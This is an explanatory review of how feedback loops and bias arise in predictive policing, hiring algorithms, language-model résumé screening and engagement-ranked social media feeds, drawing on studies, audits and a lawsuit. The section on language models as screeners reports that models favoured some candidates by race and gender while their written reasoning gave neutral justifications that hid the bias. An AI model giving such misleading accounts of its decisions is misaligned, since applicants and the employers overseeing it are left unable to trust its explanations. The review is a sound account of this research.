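Police mapped crime hot spots long before PredPol, so the software's bias has to be compared with that of the maps it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with crime records from Baltimore. It simulates 300 days of patrols under PredPol, a map of the past month's crimes and a map based on a year of crimes.

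Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. The next day's forecast used the detected crimes and, in some scenarios, residents' reports, which covered 40% of all crimes. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents' reports were included, and the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults).

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their share of police relative to their share of crime. But its advantage shrank over time, and by the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six scenarios. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the one-year map.

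The detection rule helps explain why concentration and inaccuracy went together. One officer detects 50% of the crimes in a neighbourhood, two detect 75% and three detect 87.5%. The third officer adds only 12.5 percentage points there but would add 50 in a neighbourhood with no officers. A system that keeps adding officers to the same places therefore commits too many to them and misses more crime overall.

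The bias varied with the crime data used. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol increasingly concentrated on Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes it shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios. Mount Vernon and Canton, for example, got a larger share of the police than of the crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations.

Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that they treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. Their measure of fairness therefore doesn't correct for any bias already in Baltimore's records, a weakness it shares with measures of amplification in the COMPAS research. They also used the same reporting rate everywhere and assumed that patrols never deter crime. The study is most useful for comparing how the three systems behave with the same data, and can't show which neighbourhoods in Baltimore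 have too many police.

### Real patrols

The best-known field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 boxes, drawn by either the forecasting algorithm or a police analyst. The source was chosen at random, and nobody told the officers which it was. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

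*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly (p = 0.70). Arrests inside the boxes about doubled on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more crime. The ratio of arrests to crimes was about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. Total arrests in the divisions did not increase.

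The randomisation makes this good evidence that switching from analysts' maps to the algorithm did not quickly change the racial pattern of arrests. It provides little evidence about a feedback loop. Both kinds of map used the same growing set of crime records, and the two kinds of day alternated, so any feedback from the algorithm's days would also have influenced the analysts' maps. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also can't show whether the existing pattern was fair. They lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the forecasting method.

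Brantingham and colleagues report that the trial's patrols reduced crime by 7.4% when based on the algorithm and by 3.5% when based on analysts' maps, but they write that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, overstates this result by reporting a statistically significant 7.4% reduction compared with patrols based on analysts' maps.

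In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes behind its forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to anyone. This let Jabri study what happens inside the boxes by comparing those that officers received before the change with similar ones that they would have received afterwards if the forecasts had stayed the same.

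Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, and the crime did not seem to move to nearby boxes. But racial disparities increased in two kinds of arrest. For serious violent crime, the increase came from fewer arrests of White people. For traffic incidents, there was weaker evidence that it came from more arrests of Black people.

These results also complicate the urn model, in which a patrol can only add records. If patrols deter burglaries, the next forecast for that box will be lower and the police will tend to move elsewhere, so the loop corrects itself. With traffic offences, more patrols probably mean more records, which can raise the forecast and bring still more patrols. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

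### Millions of real forecasts

Some departments did include the crimes most likely to cause a runaway loop. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup analysed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American cities and counties that PredPol had left unprotected online. In Piscataway, New Jersey, many forecasts were for traffic offences or drink-driving, and almost 9,600 were for drug crimes. PredPol replied that it advises against including crimes that involve officers' discretion, but that departments make their own decisions.

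The Markup compared the forecasts with census data on areas of about 600 to 3,000 people. For each group, the table shows the number of jurisdictions where the group's share of the population was larger in the most-targeted 5% of areas than in the whole jurisdiction, and the same count for the least-targeted 5%.

| Group | Larger share of the most-targeted areas | Larger share of the least-targeted areas |
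|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

The relationship was much weaker across all areas than at the extremes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical correlation between the number of forecasts and the size of a group was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for households earning less than $45,000 a year.

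The company's chief executive said that some places got more forecasts because their residents reported more crime. The Markup had no independent measure of crime, so it could not rule this out. Its analysis shows where the software directed police, but not whether that was out of proportion to the crime there. An earlier simulation led by one of PredPol's founders had a similar result for Indianapolis, where Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrolling as White residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy. The company did not adopt it, arguing that it would reduce protection for neighbourhoods with the most victims.

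A feedback loop also requires officers to act on the forecasts, and they may often not have done so. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed that officers responded to less than 2% of the forecasts, though the records may be incomplete. In Los Angeles, officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations. The Markup found no strong link between forecasts and arrests in the few departments that supplied data, which could mean that the loop was weak or that the data were too poor to reveal it.

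Police can also respond to a forecast without sending more patrols. At the National Academies workshop, Nancy La Vigne described a project in Newark, New Jersey, that used maps of predicted gun violence to start discussions with residents. Many of the high-risk places were around corner shops, so the project team talked to shop owners and customers and then installed street lighting. Some kinds of violent crime fell afterwards. Lighting adds no arrests to the data for the next forecast, so this use of the maps avoids the loop, although the maps can still inherit bias from older records.

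## Résumé screening that learns from past hires

Amazon began building software in 2014 to pick the best applicants from a pile of résumés, and by 2015 it had realised the software marked women down for technical jobs. Dastin (2018) made this public in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people who knew the project. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh had created 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. Amazon trained them on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men.

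Amazon's models learned how much weight to give some 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to common technical skills, but raised an applicant's score for verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They lowered the score for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and for a degree from either of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms, but nobody could be sure that they wouldn't pick up other signs of gender. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

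Bias may not have been the main reason. Dastin's sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people and gave results that were close to random. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

The report doesn't make clear what label the models learned to predict, so the cause of the bias is uncertain. If the label was Amazon's own past hiring decisions, the scores would have reflected any prejudice in those decisions. If the models simply looked for résumés that resembled earlier ones, the shortage of women among past applicants would have been enough to bias the scores. Deleting a few words fixes neither problem, because thousands of other terms can also indicate an applicant's gender.

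Because of selective labels, an employer's records also contain little information about the kinds of people it has rarely interviewed. A model trained on those records tends to recommend the familiar kinds again, which creates a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

### Interviews as a bandit problem

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) propose a way out of this loop in *Hiring as Exploration*, a working paper later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. They treat interviewing as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull may win money and also reveals a little more about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never return to a better one that started with a few losses. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also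 sees some information before each pull, as a recruiter sees a résumé before offering an interview.

Ordinary supervised learning only exploits, because it picks whoever looks best on the current data. Good strategies for bandit problems also explore. The one that Li and colleagues use, called the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's score:

score = estimated chance of being hired + α × B, where B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

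Here x is the list of the applicant's inputs and x̄ is the same list for the average applicant. V measures how much the inputs varied among past interviewees, and it grows as the firm interviews more people. B is therefore large for applicants who differ from those the firm already knows about. The researchers set α at 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

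Suppose the only input is whether someone has a theatre degree, and 100 of the firm's 1,000 past interviewees had one. For a theatre graduate, B is √(0.9/100), or about 0.095. For anyone else it is √(0.1/900), or about 0.011. The table compares two invented applicants.

| | Anna, economics | Ben, theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of being hired | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bonus (1.96 × B) | 0.02 | 0.19 |
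| Score | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Supervised learning would interview Anna, and the upper-confidence-bound rule would interview Ben. If the firm keeps interviewing theatre graduates and still hires only 10% of them, their bonus shrinks, and after about 95 more interviews Anna would rank first. If it hires 30% of them, the estimate rises and people like Ben no longer need the bonus. Exploration uses some interviews in the meantime, but it corrects a mistaken estimate that supervised learning might leave in place for years.

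### Estimating outcomes that nobody saw

Li and colleagues tested both methods on 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on the résumé alone, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

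The researchers trained the models on applications from before 2018. The models then chose among the 39,947 that arrived later and kept learning from new outcomes. The training data included only applicants who had been interviewed, and the label was whether the firm then hired them. Some commercial tools instead learn to predict whom recruiters will interview, or count everyone without an interview as a failure. Both methods treat the recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality, which is a form of label bias.

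Selective labels also complicate the test, since nobody knows how applicants who were not interviewed would have done. The researchers began with the applicants the firm did interview. Recruiters do not score applicants, so a separate model estimated their preferences from their past choices. Where those preferences conflicted with the supervised model's ranking, the firm had hired 17% to 20% of the applicants the supervised model ranked higher and 5% to 8% of those recruiters seemed to prefer.

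But recruiters might be useful because they weed out hopeless applicants, who never appear among the interviewees. To estimate results for everyone an algorithm would select, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters seldom chose. Suppose an algorithm selects 100 economists and 100 engineers. Recruiters interviewed 10 of the economists, of whom the firm hired 4, and 50 of the engineers, of whom it hired 5. The unweighted hiring rate for these 60 interviewees is 15%. With weighting, each interviewed economist counts as ten people and each interviewed engineer as two, so the estimated rate is (4 × 10 + 5 × 2)/200, or 25%.

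This works only if rejected applicants are as good as interviewed applicants with similar records. That is plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the information in the data. They did see some extra detail, such as a university's name, when the data had only its rank.

The firm assigned applications to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others. If screeners could spot hidden talent, applicants who passed a strict screener should have done better in interviews than those who passed a lenient one. They did not, which is some evidence that the screeners weren't selecting for hidden talent. Li and colleagues also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient screener. The firm hired a larger share of those who scored high on either algorithm. High scorers under the exploration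 rule were more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers under supervised learning were less likely to be.

### More diversity for a small loss of yield

The table shows the main results, with interview rates calculated from the published shares. Every method selects the same number of people.

| Method | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Black and Hispanic applicants interviewed | Other applicants interviewed | Share of interviewees hired |
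|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 32% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 10.6% | 5.0% | 27% |

Supervised learning tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire, but it more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. Adding exploration kept most of that gain in hiring and raised the Black and Hispanic share well above the recruiters' level. Both algorithms also selected a higher share of women than recruiters did (41% under supervised learning and 38% with exploration, against 34%), so the bias against women in Amazon's tool did not recur here.

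The loss of yield from exploration looks small in practice. Recruiters made about 228 hires from 2,275 interviews. At the estimated yields, the firm could make as many hires from about 710 interviews with supervised learning or 840 with exploration. The gap also seemed to close over the 16 months, as supervised learning's yield fell and exploration's held steady, though the estimates are noisy.

These percentages come from the weighting method, so they are less certain than a count of real hires would be. The finding that the algorithms outperformed the recruiters is better supported, because all three checks produced that result.

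Exploration doesn't aim at diversity and would stop selecting a group that did badly. In a simulation, Li and colleagues steadily improved Black applicants' prospects until the firm would have hired every one. The exploration rule detected the change much sooner than supervised learning did. When they worsened minority applicants' prospects instead, the rule selected far fewer of them.

### Leaving out race, and using quotas

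The exploration model's inputs included each applicant's race and gender, so it could give Black and Hispanic applicants a larger bonus for belonging to groups the firm had rarely interviewed. American law may not allow this. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' level. The yield fell only slightly. An employer worried about lawsuits should probably expect a share closer to 14%.

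The blinded model also selected a larger share of Asian applicants, 63% instead of 43%, while the White share fell from 33% to 23%. Most applicants were Asian, so when the model could see race, being Asian was a common trait that reduced an applicant's bonus. Hiding race removed that reduction, and Asian applicants' less common work and educational backgrounds made them look unusual to the model.

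Recruiters selected Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews at 69% of the rate for everyone else, and the supervised learning model selected them at 29%, so both would fail the 80% rule in American employment guidelines. The exploration model that was given applicants' race would also fail, because it selected everyone else at 47% of the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants. The blinded version brought the gap between these two broad groups within the guideline, but it selected White applicants at about 69% of the rate for Asian applicants.

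A firm could instead use supervised learning with a quota that matches interviews to the mix of applicants. When the researchers tried this, the yield dropped to about 10%. They attribute the drop to applications arriving continuously, because a quota applied to every 100 applicants forces the firm to interview someone from each group even when that group has no strong candidate that week. This explanation seems incomplete, because the firm interviews about six people in every 100, and one of those places went to a Black or Hispanic applicant. Even if that person never got the job, the other five could have kept the overall yield near 27%. The rest of the drop must come from other features of this quota, such as its limits on White and Asian applicants, so the result is weak evidence about more flexible quotas.

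### What a live trial might change

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms only on old records, so neither one decided who got an interview. The models could learn an applicant's outcome only if the company's recruiters had also chosen that person. If the exploration rule picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five, so its uncertainty about theatre graduates stayed high, and so did their bonus. In a live system the bonuses would shrink faster, so the 24.3% may overstate how many Black and Hispanic applicants exploration would go on selecting.

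The label also measures only whether the firm made an offer that the applicant accepted, so any prejudice among interviewers remains in it. Job performance would be a better test, but only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Those few ratings show no sign that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers.

The researchers found no report of an employer using a bandit method to screen applicants. Early adopters might gain more than later ones, because part of the benefit comes from finding good people whom other firms overlook.

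### Language models as screeners

A general language model can screen résumés without seeing any of a firm's past hires. Its bias comes from the text it learned from and the later training that shapes its answers. Auditors usually test for this bias with a method from field experiments on human employers, in which researchers send out identical applications under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites one such experiment with about 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names reduced the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

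Early audits of language models mostly found bias in the same direction. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) collected over two million model-written emails telling applicants the outcome, and found that the models tended to favour White applicants. That year Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with women in only 11.1% of tests. When the same three models later ranked equally qualified White and Black men for an experiment on human reviewers, White men took about 83% of the top places.

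Later models often favour Black names instead. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443. That is a gap of 2.1 percentage points, close to the human figure. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap.

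The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then improved. That fits the order of the results, but they did not test it. The older generation also consists of a single model, GPT-3.5, and another audit got a different result for it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction on JobFair, a benchmark that used real anonymised résumés. The direction of bias seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

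Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. All five gave men a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions used the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, so an audit that checked only interview decisions would miss the pay gap.

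Small changes to the instructions can also make a model's screening more biased. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took tests in which leading models showed little bias after a warning against discrimination, and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the warnings still in place, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications and no sign of the bias.

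Removing names did not reliably solve the problem, because models could infer race from other details, such as membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. The researchers computed the average activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and used the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. For example, if male résumés averaged 3 on the gender direction and female résumés averaged 1, every résumé would get a 2.

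The method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college, which suggests that it acts on what the model infers as well as on what the résumé states. General ability fell by less than 0.5% in some models and by 1% to 3.7% in others. Employers can use the method only with models whose internal activations they can edit, which rules out most commercial services.

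Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that training teaches models to give unbiased answers to direct questions while hidden biases grow with each generation. Their evidence covers many tasks besides hiring, including judgments of people by their dialect. The name-swapping audits don't support such a general claim about hiring, because the gap between White and Black names in OpenAI's models fell from 2.1 points to almost nothing.

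Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite experiments in which models selecting people from invented groups came to favour some groups over others, although the groups were equally good. Because the groups were invented, the models couldn't have learned a prejudice about them from training text. Too little exploration is a likely cause, since a model that gets good early results from one group and keeps choosing it collects no evidence that the others are as good.

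### Human reviewers who follow the advice

Companies often respond to concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes for each job, and in most rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's. The researchers based the "moderate" level of bias on how real models ranked such résumés.

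Participants had to choose an odd number of candidates, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate ended up favouring one side. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
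| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants showed no clear preference. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever direction it went. The recommendations often swayed even people who rated them as poor. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

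However, the design made following the advice easy to justify. The four main candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie didn't have to choose a weaker one. The experiment shows that bias can pass through a human reviewer when candidates are close, as top applicants often are, but not that reviewers would accept a clearly weaker candidate because a model recommended one. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers left out of the analysis any round in which a participant chose him.

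Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before choosing candidates. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced bias by 13% and suggests that companies might include such tests in training. The paper itself is more cautious, reporting that the test's effect differed between high-status and low-status jobs but that none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. To keep reviewers' judgments independent, a company could more simply have them record their choices before they see the software's.

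### Workday and American law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a substantial disadvantage without a good business reason. A screening model that isn't given applicants' race can still have a disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which left more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and to states and cities.

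New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to arrange bias audits of automated hiring tools. Comparing selection rates in such an audit can reveal large disparities, like the one supervised learning produced in *Hiring as Exploration*. This comparison is much less sensitive to the gaps that name-swapping tests find. If a model accepted 30% of White applicants and 27.9% of equally qualified Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.93, well above the 80% guideline. Over a million applications from Black candidates, the same gap would mean 21,000 fewer interviews.

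The most closely watched lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action filed in 2023 against a company whose software many large employers use to handle applications. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminate against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. On 22 June 2026 she allowed most of the newer claims to go ahead, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

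Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws don't protect people elsewhere who apply for jobs outside the state. Lin disagreed, because the alleged conduct took place at the company's California headquarters. If that view holds, a software company based in California could face claims under state law from applicants around the world. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

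Workday denies this, saying that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Neither point fully answers the plaintiffs. People may follow a recommendation closely even when the decision is formally theirs, and one of the claims Lin allowed concerns inputs that reveal a protected trait indirectly. The plaintiffs allege that the software can screen out people with disabilities because of gaps in their employment history, which illness often causes. Testing that claim would require comparing how the software scores applicants with and without such gaps, using records that Workday and its customers hold.

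## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

A social media company can record what users do with every post it shows them, whereas an employer never learns how most rejected applicants would have done. Systems that rank feeds therefore have plenty of data, but the data consist of clicks, likes and comments, which are only a proxy for what people value.

### How a feed ranks posts

Users of Twitter (now called X) write about 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform removes clearly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user, and ranks them. To do the ranking, a model predicts the chance that the user will take each of several actions on each post. As Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* explains, a formula then weights each type of action by how strong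 a sign of value the designers think it is:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted chance of one action, such as a like, and each w is the number of points that action is worth. The model learns the p's from data, but people choose the w's. The table scores three invented posts, with a like worth 1 point and a comment worth either 5 or 30.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
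|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photo | 30% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| News article | 15% | 3% | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Political insult | 5% | 4% | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Changing one weight reverses the order, although the predictions stay the same. The insult is 25 percentage points less likely than the photo to get a like and 2 points more likely to get a comment, so it ranks above the photo once a comment is weighted more than 12.5 times as heavily as a like.

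Real formulas often have hundreds of extra terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and on leaked and published company research.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Metz, who reported on internal documents for CNN Business, writes that the company planned a new ranking metric that December and launched it in early 2018. It called the metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the weights that the Wall Street Journal published:

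| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied these points according to the relationship between the people involved, such as whether they were friends.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, dates the five points for emoji reactions to 2017. Facebook's researchers soon saw a problem, and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member's warning that the weights could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". According to Nieman Lab (2021), a 2019 report found that MSI had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages.

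Some critics thought the newspaper's headline was unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that all five new emojis, including "love" and "haha", had the same weight. A Cato Institute commentary adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. Both points are correct, but they don't answer the staff member's concern, because ranking compares individual posts. A post with a thousand "angry" reactions got the same boost from them as a post with a thousand "love" reactions.

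Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the change in a news report reposted by Canal Meio, saying that the company had tested several versions before launch and aimed to improve people's experience. The company's tests gave slight evidence of an improvement. In a 2018 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, MSI raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with and without the new ranking.

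Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. In 2021 it also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. If comments were worth nothing in the example above, the wedding photo would rank first and the insult last.

### What users say they want

Comparing a person's ranked feed with an unranked one gives stronger evidence of what ranking does. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

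The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings usually vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
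| Hostility to the author's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed left readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought pleasant feelings bring people back. Overall, readers wanted the ranked tweets a little more than the chronological ones, but among political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less.

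The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see, out of about twenty. This "stated preference" feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed contained fewer tweets from people on that side. Asking users what they want could therefore make feeds calmer but more one-sided.

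A small change seems to avoid this. Many tweets tied on users' ratings, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. But nobody used either version as a live feed, and a real platform would choose from many more than twenty tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

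### Switching the algorithm on and off

It is unclear whether an angrier feed changes people's opinions. For a study published in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. The change reduced their use of the platforms and altered the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

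*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch from their usual feed and others stayed on it, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

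| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. About three times as many people took part in the second comparison as in the first, so a small sample doesn't explain its lack of significant effects. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

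The researchers think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users then followed those accounts. After seven weeks, posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had not. Someone who turns the algorithm off keeps following the same accounts, so an experiment that only turns it off can miss its earlier influence. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their chronological comparison has the same problem, so it may understate the effect of ranking.

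However, the group that switched the algorithm on came entirely from the 24% of participants who had earlier chosen the chronological feed. These users may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, which could also explain the result.

Another experiment reranked one kind of post and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For ten days, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Seeing more of them immediately made people sadder and angrier, and the reranking also affected how much people disliked the other party. According to Milli and colleagues, moving the hostile posts down did not reduce liking or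 sharing.

These results are compatible because replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. For example, when Guess and colleagues removed the ranking from Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, because the normal feed had also filtered for quality. None of the experiments can show how ranking changes what people post, since every participant still saw posts written for a platform that rewards engagement.

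### Short-run gains and long-run use

If companies over-optimise engagement, changes that raise it now should lower use or satisfaction later. Companies could easily miss this, because they usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer "quality" terms in its ranking formula. This mainly weakened the limits on clickbait and pages full of advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that after one month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A test of a month or less would therefore have favoured removing these terms, which would have reduced activity in the long run.

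YouTube found something similar over a shorter period when it began to demote "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. In 2012, YouTube had also started ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run.

A likely reason is that people take time to learn. Users click on misleading headlines at first and start opening the app less often only after many disappointments. The experiments did not test this explanation, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for Facebook's later loss.

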